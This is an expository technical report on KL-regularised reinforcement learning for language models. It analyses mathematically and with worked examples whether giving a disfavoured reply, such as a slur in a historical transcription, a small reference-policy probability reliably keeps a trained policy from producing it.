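# Using a low-probability reference policy to keep a learned policy from undesirable actions

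## What a reference policy is and how the KL penalty uses it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program through rewards. In each situation the program takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. Training makes high-reward actions more likely. The program's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many training methods also use a second, fixed policy, called the *reference policy*, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the program's policy departs from it.

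A designer can use this penalty to discourage an action by giving it a small probability in the reference policy, hoping that the trained policy will take it only when nothing else is as good. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) discusses this idea for an action that one wants to "avoid whenever possible", such as a controversial phrase in computer-generated text. Ruling the phrase out altogether could be a mistake, because in some situations the best result may depend on it.

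Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can be described as policies in two ways. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. We can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation, or the whole response as a single action and the user's prompt as the situation. Both descriptions concern the same policy, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. Training with such a reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reference policy is most often a copy of the model from just before this training began.

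A reply that contains a slur is nearly always worse than some reply without one, but a historian who asks for an exact transcription of an old letter may need it. Such a reply is a *disfavoured action*, one that the designer wants the model to avoid and that the reference policy gives a small probability ε.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of departure from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Fix one situation, and write $\pi(a)$ for the probability that the trained policy gives to action $a$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for the probability under the reference. Then

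$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over actions drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's trained probability and its reference probability. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a prompt, a plain one and one with the slur, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. A trained policy that picks each reply half the time has a divergence of

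$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}=-0.342+1.956=1.614\text{ nats}.$$

The whole penalty comes from the slur reply. The plain reply contributes a small negative amount because the trained policy now gives it less often than the reference does.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies gives a different number:

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}=0.676-0.039=0.637\text{ nats}.$$

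The average is now over actions drawn from the reference, which gives the slur reply in one draw out of a hundred. If the reference probability of the slur reply falls to 0.0001, the first divergence rises to 3.91 nats and the second only to 0.69. For this half-and-half policy, the first grows without limit as ε approaches zero, but the second never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. The second divergence penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to actions that are common under the reference, and it would be infinite if the policy never gave the plain reply.

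A designer who wants to discourage a rare action therefore needs the first direction. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the reverse KL to the reference policy and reports that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. Software estimates it from samples. The model writes a response, the model and the reference each compute the log-probability of every token in it, and the estimate is the difference between the two totals. A disfavoured response therefore adds to the measured penalty only when the model writes it.

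### The objective and the policy that maximises it

A policy that maximises reward alone puts all of its probability on the best-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Real reward models are also imperfect, and Lambert lists symptoms of optimising too hard against one, including repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in badly wrong answers.

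The *KL-regularised objective* subtracts the divergence from the expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r(a)$ is the reward of action $a$, and the *penalty weight* β is a positive number, the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. Jhaveri and colleagues call it the temperature and write it as τ, while *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) writes it as 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. This report uses β for all of these.

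Exactly one policy maximises this objective, and a few lines of algebra find it. Start by giving every action a weight, its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β:

$$w(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

The weights do not generally add up to one. Let $Z$ be their sum, and divide by it to get a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

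To see that $\pi^*$ is the maximiser, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\beta\ln Z.$$

Substitute this into $J(\pi)$. The reference probabilities in the reward term cancel those in the penalty, which leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is a penalty for differing from $\pi^*$, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

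*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result in this way. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on fitting a language model's responses to individual users, derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to one. It uses the objective's strict concavity to show that the solution is unique.

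The formula describes an ideal policy, $\pi^*$, which training algorithms only approximate and the network may be unable to represent exactly. Nobody can list every response a language model might write, and Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, against reading the formula as a recipe for doing so. A theorem about $\pi^*$ therefore applies to the policy that training aims at, which the actual model may not match.

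The sum $Z$ drops out when one compares two actions:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Actions with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference. Even a good response has a tiny probability when taken as a whole. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. A low probability therefore doesn't by itself make a response undesirable. The relevant comparison is between the total probability the reference gives to the slur replies and the total it gives to the replies that could replace them.

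### The soft value

The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the highest score that any policy can reach on the objective. Written out, it is the *soft value*:

$$V=\beta\ln\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

With it the optimal policy takes a form that is easier to read:

$$\pi^*(a)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{(r(a)-V)/\beta}.$$

If an action's reward is above $V$, the exponential is greater than one and the action becomes more probable than it was in the reference. If the reward is below $V$, the action becomes less probable, and if it equals $V$, the action's probability stays the same.

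The soft value always lies between the reference policy's average reward and the best reward on offer, and β determines where. Consider three ordinary replies with rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability, β = 1 | Optimal probability, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

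The reference's average reward is 0.7. With β = 1, the soft value is 1.03, so only C gains probability. With β = 5, the soft value drops to 0.76, and B gains probability as well, even though C's reward is clearly higher. A heavy penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, but it also raises the probability of any action that beats the reference's average reward by a modest margin. As β shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the best reward among the actions with nonzero probability under the reference, and the policy concentrates on the actions that earn that reward.

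The same formula applies to single tokens, except that a token's long-run value replaces the reward, because a token usually receives no reward by itself. This long-run value is the expected reward for the finished text minus the penalties still to come. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) gives the optimal policy as the reference policy times the exponential of the *advantage* divided by β, where the advantage is the long-run value minus the soft value.

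### Reference as prior, reward as evidence

In a 2022 paper, Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence. The reference policy is the prior, the factor $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A small ε is therefore a strong prior against the disfavoured action, but strong enough evidence can outweigh it as long as ε is above zero. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimal policy is then exactly the reference model's distribution of texts, conditional on their being inoffensive. The objective and the theory behind it are older than the 2022 paper. Natasha Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned sequence models with this objective in 2017, Sergey Levine set out the general theory of control as inference in a 2018 tutorial,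 and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues supplied a practical recipe for language models in 2019.

### Zero is a prohibition, a small number is a price

A reference probability of exactly zero, unlike a very small one, forbids an action, because the weight $w(a)$ is then zero whatever the reward and any policy that takes the action has an infinite divergence from the reference. Korbak and colleagues describe such a rule for a dialogue system that must never curse. It sets the reference probability of every text with a curse word to zero and keeps the other texts in their original proportions.

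If the reference policy gives the disfavoured action any positive probability ε, the KL penalty for taking it is finite, so a large enough reward can always outweigh it. A policy that always takes the action has a divergence of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ from the reference, which makes its penalty $\beta\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. This is 4.6β when ε is one in a hundred and 13.8β when ε is one in a million. The penalty grows as the action becomes rarer in the reference, but only logarithmically, so making the action ten thousand times rarer only triples the penalty.

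When the reference policy is a language model, the KL penalty normally discourages actions without forbidding them. As Zhao notes, language models usually give every token some probability, even if the probability of a particular sequence is extremely small. Forbidding an action entirely takes an extra step, such as removing tokens from the list of options before the model selects one.

The hope that the trained policy will take a disfavoured action only when that action is optimal cannot be met literally. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy, and presents this as protection against collapse. It also means that the optimal policy always has some chance of taking a disfavoured action. A more useful version of the hope, the *only-when-optimal guarantee*, is that the trained policy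 gives a disfavoured action a non-negligible probability only if no other action has a higher expected reward.

This is an unusual use of a reference policy. Engineers mostly add the KL penalty to keep training stable, although Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, argues that they can also use it to select deliberately among equally good solutions. Jhaveri and colleagues prove a form of the guarantee that a policy takes a disfavoured action only if that action is optimal, for one training scheme in which the penalty shrinks to zero. They also describe cases where the standard scheme takes the disfavoured action with probability arbitrarily close to one. Whether a small reference probability provides the guarantee depends on ε, β, how the rewards compare, and whether the reward measures what the designer cares about.

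## One choice with a small reference probability on the disfavoured action

Suppose the historian's model has only two possible replies: a plain reply that leaves the slur out, and a slur reply that copies it exactly. The reference gives the slur reply probability ε and the plain reply 1 − ε. The *reward gap* Δ is the slur reply's reward minus the plain reply's. The earlier formula for comparing two actions gives the odds of the slur reply under the optimal policy:

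$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{slur})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})}=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The policy plays the slur reply more than half the time when the odds exceed one, which happens when

$$\Delta>\beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For small ε, the right-hand side is almost exactly β ln(1/ε), the penalty for always choosing the slur reply. That reply becomes the more likely choice once its extra reward exceeds this penalty.

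Let ε be one in a million and Δ be 1. With β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and the policy gives the slur reply 2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 squares the factor to about 485 million, and the policy gives the slur reply 99.8% of the time. The two replies are equally likely at β = 0.072.

The table gives the reward gap at which the disfavoured action reaches a probability of one half.

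| Reference probability ε | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 1 in a million | 1.38 | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.021 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no gap can exceed 1, so an entry above 1 means the policy can never prefer the disfavoured action. Moving down a column changes the threshold much less than moving along a row. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10<sup>43</sup>, which more than offsets any ε a designer is likely to choose.

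GX-Chen and colleagues also checked the threshold in a simulation with two good outcomes. The common one had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the rare one had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. According to the formula, the trained policy should make them equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. The trained policy preferred the common outcome at β = 0.15 and the rare one at β = 0.10.

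Some engineers periodically reset the reference to the current policy during training, which also lowers the threshold. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training with penalty weight β, each using the previous round's optimal policy as its reference, have the same optimum as a single round with penalty weight β/k. In the slur example, with β = 0.1 in both rounds, the probability of the slur reply is 2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second. The equivalence applies to ideal optima. In the paper's experiments, it held for the reward model's scores, but resets produced higher true reward than a smaller β did.

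### Three limits

Whether a tiny ε or a weak penalty produces good behaviour depends on which of the two shrinks, and how fast.

If β stays fixed while ε goes to zero, the odds of the slur reply also go to zero for any finite reward gap. The policy then avoids the slur reply even when it is the only useful one, as it is for the historian.

Now hold ε fixed and let β go to zero. Only the sign of Δ matters in the end: the probability of the slur reply goes to one if the reply is better and to zero if it is worse. This is the limit in which the designer's hope comes true. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a version with any number of options and a reference that gives each of them some probability. Once the gap between the best and second-best reward, divided by β, passes a finite threshold, the optimal policy puts nearly everything on the best option.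 They count this as a failure, because their options are strategies for solving reasoning problems and they want the model to keep several. For the KL penalty the threshold is easy to write down. If the best action has reference probability q, it gets at least 1 − δ whenever

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\beta}\ge\ln\frac{1-q}{q}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

An action with a reference probability of one in a million therefore reaches 99% once the gap is 18.4 times β.

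The two can also shrink together. Choose a positive number c and set ε = exp(−c/β). The odds become

$$\frac{e^{(\Delta-c)/\beta}}{1-\varepsilon},$$

so as β goes to zero the policy plays the slur reply only if its advantage exceeds c. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* explains why. The negative of the KL divergence equals the policy's entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability) plus the average log reference probability. The regularised objective is therefore

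$$J(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\bigl[r(a)+\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\bigr]+\beta H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy. In this form the reference is simply a change to the rewards, and it lowers the reward of the slur reply by exactly c. A designer who knows how much reward the avoidance is worth can work backwards from c to ε. With c = 0.5, ε should be about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.05 and about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> at β = 0.01. If ε shrinks much more slowly than this, for example in proportion to β, the price β ln(1/ε) goes to zero and the policy behaves as it does with a fixed ε.

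### Ties

Actions with equal rewards keep their reference odds relative to each other whatever the value of β, so weakening the penalty doesn't promote a correct but unusual answer over an equally rewarded common one. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a drawback, but it is an advantage for a designer who wants to avoid the slur. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy approaches the *optimality-filtered reference*, which is the reference restricted to the actions with the highest reward and rescaled to sum to one. A disfavoured action that ties for the highest reward therefore keeps the low odds the designer gave it relative to the other best actions.

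The protection works only if the two replies' rewards are equal or differ by very little compared with β. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.02 raises the probability of the slur reply from one in a million to 99.8%.

Some training methods remove the protection on purpose. GX-Chen and colleagues propose one that makes all good answers equally likely. It picks a common good answer as an anchor, then gives every answer above a quality threshold the anchor's reward plus a bonus. The bonus is β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's reference probability to the answer's, which exactly cancels the effect of the reference. If the plain reply and the slur reply both pass the threshold, the probability of the slur reply rises from one in a million to one half.

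### A third action can break the guarantee

With only two actions and a positive β, the disfavoured action gains probability only if it is better. If the slur reply is worse, Δ is negative and the exponential factor is below one, so the reply's probability falls below ε. The only-when-optimal guarantee therefore holds here, though it can fail with three or more actions.

The model can refuse the historian's request, transcribe the letter with the slur, or transcribe it with the slur masked and a note explaining the change. Suppose the masked version has the highest reward, but the reference almost never produces it. Each weight below is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, with β = 0.05.

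| Reply | Reward | Reference probability | Weight | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | about 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.0015% |
| Transcription with the slur | 0.9 | about 0.001 | 65,660 | 99.998% |
| Masked transcription with a note | 1 | 1 in a billion | 0.49 | 0.0007% |

The policy prints the slur almost every time, although the masked version earns 0.1 more reward. That extra reward multiplies the masked version's odds relative to the slur version by only 7.4, and those odds started at one to a million. The slur version is the most likely reply for every β between about 0.0072 and 0.13. Below that range the masked version is most likely, and above it the refusal is.

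A short calculation gives a condition under which this cannot happen. Let the best action have reference probability q, and let a disfavoured action with reference probability ε fall short of it by a reward of g. Then

$$\pi^*(\text{disfavoured})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{q}\,e^{-g/\beta}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

So the guarantee holds for any β if ε is much smaller than q. The best action therefore has to be reasonably common in the reference, and a small ε is not enough by itself. In the example, ε/q is a million, so the bound is useless. Raising the masked version's reference probability to 0.001 would give it 88% of the probability under the optimal policy and leave the slur version with 12%. The designer would still need a smaller β or ε to make the slur rare.

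### Does the estimated value matter?

Some researchers treat the reference as a stronger barrier. In *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study programs that learn a two-player game from a fixed set of recorded play. These programs can greatly overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in the recordings. The usual remedy is to subtract an explicit penalty for uncertainty, but Chen and colleagues argue that the KL penalty can replace it. They say an action whose reference probability is approximately zero receives negligible probability "regardless of the estimated Q-value" (the long-run reward that the program expects from the action).

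The claim is correct if the reference probability is exactly zero. For a positive ε it needs a limit on the estimates. Suppose all of them lie within a range of width R. The soft value is then at least the bottom of the range, so

$$\pi^*(a)\le\varepsilon\,e^{R/\beta}.$$

The action's probability is negligible if R is well below β ln(1/ε). With R = 1 and ε of one in a million, a β of at least 0.11 keeps the probability below 1%. With β = 0.05, the bound is 485, which is too high to limit a probability, and the action can reach 99.8%, as in the first example.

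An algorithm can enforce such a limit by clipping its reward estimates. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* adds a bonus to the estimated reward of actions it has rarely tried, then clips the total to between 0 and 1, so an overestimate can multiply an action's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) uses a constant of the same form, $e^{m/\beta}$, to measure how far joint play can shift from the reference in a game with $m$ players.

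In the games that Chen and colleagues analyse, rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, but this does not put a fixed limit on the values. One player's value includes the other player's KL penalty, which can be as large as β ln(1/α), where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference. Making an action rarer therefore widens the range of possible values. For a game of H steps, the paper proves that the log of the ratio between trained and reference probabilities is at most

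$$2H\left(\frac{1}{\beta}+\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

For every action this is larger than ln(1/ε), so it does not even rule out a probability of one.

The paper's main theorem assumes a much heavier penalty. Its condition rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}+\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\le\frac{1}{4H^2}.$$

The right-hand side is at most one quarter, so α must be at least 0.78. Two actions cannot both have a probability of 0.78, so the condition holds only if the reference always plays a single action in each situation. The theorem therefore does not cover a reference with a rare but possible action, which is the case the claim is about.

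*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) considers making the penalty weight β grow with the square of the number of steps, to control an exponential factor in its guarantees. It warns that if the penalty is strong enough, the reference policy may meet the accuracy target without any learning from data.

### Many disfavoured actions

A language model can phrase a reply with a slur in countless ways. The odds of producing any of them are

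$$\frac{\sum_{a\in D}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b\notin D}\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}},$$

where D is the set of disfavoured replies. If every reply in D has one reward and every other reply has another, this reduces to the two-action formula, with ε equal to the total reference probability of D. Ten thousand wordings with a probability of one in ten billion each are equivalent to a single reply with a probability of one in a million.

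When rewards differ within D, a few replies can determine the result. Suppose the slur replies have a total reference probability of 1%, and every reply has a reward of 0 except one slur reply, the exact transcription, which has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million. The average reward of the slur replies under the reference is then 0.0001. But at β = 0.05, the exact transcription has a weight of 485, against 0.99 for all the plain replies together, and the policy produces a slur 99.8% of the time. The two-action formula still works for groups if Δ is the difference between their soft values, each computed from the reference restricted to that group, rather than the difference between their average rewards.

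### A limit on the total divergence

A designer can limit the KL divergence to a budget of K nats, instead of fixing β, and maximise reward within that budget. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes that the solution has the same exponential form, with the penalty weight chosen so that the policy uses exactly K nats. The budget also limits the probability that the policy can give to the disfavoured set D, whatever the rewards are.

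Let ε be the reference probability of D and p its probability under the trained policy. The divergence splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\left[p\ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right]+p\,\mathrm{KL}_D+(1-p)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The bracket is the divergence for a choice between two options, "in D" and "not in D". The terms $\mathrm{KL}_D$ and $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{rest}}$ measure how much the policy rearranges probability inside each group. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives this split by writing each action's probability as the probability of its group times its probability within that group. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies a similar split to a model of training with several good and several bad actions.

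The terms for rearrangement cannot be negative, so the bracket is at most K. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which merging outcomes never increases the KL divergence. The same step applies whether or not the rare event is desirable, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses it to calculate how far a model must move from its reference to make a rare correct solution common.

To get a simple bound on p, expand the bracket. The terms $p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$ are never below −ln 2, and $(1-p)\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$ is never negative. What remains is

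$$K\ge p\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-\ln 2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For an ε of one in a million, the bound compares with the exact maximum as follows.

| Budget K (nats) | Bound on p | Exact maximum of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 41.2% | 41.1% |
| 10 | 77.4% | 76.3% |

The exact maximum reaches 100% at only 13.8 nats, the divergence from the reference policy when the learned policy always plays the action. The maximum depends only on K and ε, not on how many actions D contains. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, recall earlier work proving that, likewise, for a broad family of divergences, the largest probability an event can reach within the limit depends on the event only through its reference probability.

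Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the two-option calculation to commercial language models that advise organisations, and treats the vendor's training as a KL budget. If the model recommends one option with probability 0.90, changing its preference takes a divergence of at least 0.51 nats. At 0.999, it takes at least 2.76 nats. Park concludes that a strong initial preference is effectively irreversible when the budget is small. But the minimum divergence grows slowly as the preference gets stronger. Each further tenfold reduction in the rare option's probability adds about 1.15 nats, so changing the preference takes only 6.2 nats even when that probability is one in a million.

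The budget in Mroueh's formulation is also an average over prompts, so a policy can stay close to the reference on most prompts and diverge sharply on a few. If the model has an incentive to give a one-in-a-million reply on 1% of prompts, it can do so on all of them with an average divergence of 0.14 nats. The bound still holds for the average of p across prompts, but it gives little protection on any particular prompt.

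### A cap on the probability ratio

A different rule limits how much any action's probability can grow, by requiring $\pi(a)\le C\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ for a fixed number C. Summing over the disfavoured set gives $\pi(D)\le C\varepsilon$. With C = 100, a set with a reference probability of one in a million can reach a probability of at most one in ten thousand, regardless of the rewards. This rule allows a KL divergence of at most ln C, or 4.6 nats here, but a policy limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could choose actions from the same set about 38% of the time.

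*Best-of-n* sampling is a practical method that satisfies such a cap. It draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. A disfavoured response can be kept only if it is drawn at least once, so its probability is at most nε. Mroueh proves, under mild conditions, that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. A policy constrained only by a KL limit of 5.9 nats could take an action with a reference probability of one in a million 48% of the time, whereas best-of-1,000 takes it at most 0.1% of the time.

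If the rewards have a limited range R, the KL penalty also implies a cap, $\pi^*(a)\le\varepsilon e^{R/\beta}$, with $C=e^{R/\beta}$. For R = 1, the action's probability can increase at most 22,000-fold at β = 0.1 and 485-million-fold at β = 0.05.

Other divergences fall between a KL budget and a cap. Aigner-Horev and colleagues study a family that includes a version of the chi-squared divergence, which averages half the squared difference between the probability ratio and one. With a limit of ρ on that divergence, the two-option calculation gives

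$$p\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{2\rho\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For ρ = 1 and ε of one in a million, the maximum p is 0.14%. Playing the action with certainty would take a ρ of about 500,000. Lowering ε therefore reduces the maximum p far more under this limit than under a KL budget, where the maximum falls only in proportion to 1/ln(1/ε).

A KL budget can act like a cap under one extra condition. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a "safe" one and bounds how much more likely any event, such as copying a protected work, can become. If the log of the probability ratio between the two models is nearly always close to its average, the event's probability is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the safe model, plus a small remainder for the exceptions. The policy that uses 1 nat of KL to play a one-in-a-million action 9.5% of the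 time fails this condition. Its log-ratio is −0.1 for the ordinary action and 11.5 for the rare one, and neither is close to the average of 1.

The cap's drawback is that it also applies when the disfavoured action is the right one. For the policy to give the historian the slur reply with probability 1, C must be at least 1/ε. But a cap that high doesn't restrict the slur reply in any other situation where the reference also gives it probability ε.

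## Many steps and a vanishing penalty

When a program makes a single choice, a vanishing penalty works as intended, because the optimal policy approaches the optimality-filtered reference. Jhaveri and colleagues show that when a program makes many choices in a row, the policy reached in the usual limit may be much more likely to choose the disfavoured action than an equally good alternative. They also prove that using two penalty weights instead of one restores the guarantee.

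Their theorem concerns programs that move between *states*. A state contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a language model, the state is the text so far. Each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, sometimes at random. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *action value* of an action is the expected discounted total of rewards if the program takes that action and then follows a given policy. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of action a in state s when the program acts as well as possible afterwards. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher $Q^*$.

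### Later penalties lower the value of an action

In a problem with many steps, the program pays β times the KL divergence in every state it visits. The usual objective has one β for the whole problem. *Advantage Matching* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, uses this objective and notes that exactly one policy maximises it. Three equations describe that policy:

$$Q_\beta(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V_\beta(s')\bigr],$$

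$$V_\beta(s)=\beta\ln\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta},$$

$$\pi_\beta(a|s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(Q_\beta(s,a)-V_\beta(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $V_\beta$ is the soft value computed from action values instead of immediate rewards. If the problem has a last step, one can solve the equations backwards from that step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defines the values of a language model's partial responses this way, starting with the reward for the finished response and working back one token at a time.

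The value $Q_\beta$ is lower than $Q^*$ because it includes the penalties the program will incur later. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) points out that putting $Q^*$ into the policy formula would leave out these penalties and would not, in general, solve the regularised problem.

As β goes to zero, $Q_\beta$ rises towards $Q^*$, provided the reference gives every action some probability. Later penalties still affect the policy because its formula divides the values by β. If these penalties lower an action's value by 8β, dividing by β leaves 8, so the action's odds fall by a factor of $e^8$, about 3,000, however small β becomes.

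### A tie that later penalties break

Suppose the historian's model writes its reply in two steps. It first writes the disputed word, either as the exact slur or in masked form, and then finishes the reply. The reference assigns a probability of 1% to the slur and 99% to the masked form. After the slur, every ending gets a reward of 1. After the masked form, an ending gets a reward of 1 if it includes a note explaining the change and 0 otherwise, and the reference writes such a note once in 10,000 times. The discount is 0.9.

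Both first moves have a $Q^*$ of 0.9, so they tie. But finishing well after the masked form requires an ending that is rare in the reference, which costs ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. For small β, the values with the penalty included are therefore

$$Q_\beta(\text{slur})=0.9,\qquad Q_\beta(\text{masked})\approx 0.9\,(1-9.21\beta)=0.9-8.29\beta.$$

The odds of the slur are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\;e^{8.29\beta/\beta}\approx 40,$$

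and the policy writes the slur 98% of the time. A designer who looked only at the first move would have expected 1%.

A theorem of Jhaveri and colleagues explains the result. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the shared-weight policy has a unique limit as β goes to zero. The limit is the optimal policy with the smallest total KL divergence from the reference policy, discounted and summed over the states the program visits. The theorem requires at least one optimal policy for which this total is finite.

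The proof compares the regularised policy with any optimal policy. The regularised policy does at least as well once the penalty is included, and no better on reward alone, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot be larger. As the penalty vanishes, it also reaches the maximum reward, so in the limit it is the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence. In the example, its total KL divergence is 4.6 nats, compared with 8.2 for the optimality-filtered reference.

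The slur becomes the more likely first move once the reference probability of the note falls below about 0.6%, so the note does not have to be as rare as one in 10,000. A series of moderately unlikely moves has the same effect. If the masked form led to 13 moves in a row, each with only one good option whose reference probability was one half, their total discounted penalty would also make the slur the more likely first move.

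With a positive β, the slur can be more likely than the masked form even when its discounted return is lower. At β = 0.05, the shared-weight policy writes the slur more than half the time unless the slur's discounted return is at least 0.18 below that of the masked form.

For a language model without a discount, we can also understand the shared-weight limit by treating each whole response as one action. The one-step result then applies, and the limit is the reference restricted to the best complete responses. The reference produces a complete reply with the slur 1% of the time and a masked reply with a note 0.0099% of the time, so the slur version makes up 99% of the replies with the full reward. The shared-weight limit keeps the reference odds between whole replies, but the designer set the odds of a particular word. Zhang proves the equivalence between whole responses and single tokens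 for text generation where each token leads to one definite next state. The equivalence can fail when the model uses tools with random outputs, because the policy can't make a favourable output more likely.

### Estimating with one weight and acting with another

Jhaveri and colleagues separate the two jobs that β does in the equations. They estimate action values with a small penalty weight σ, then use those values in a policy with a larger weight β:

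$$\pi_{\beta,\sigma}(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q_\sigma(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Both weights then go to zero, with σ shrinking fast enough that σ/β also goes to zero, for example by setting σ = β². The paper calls this method the *temperature decoupling gambit*, after the chess openings that give up material for a better position. At any positive β, the resulting policy is not optimal for the objective with penalty weight β.

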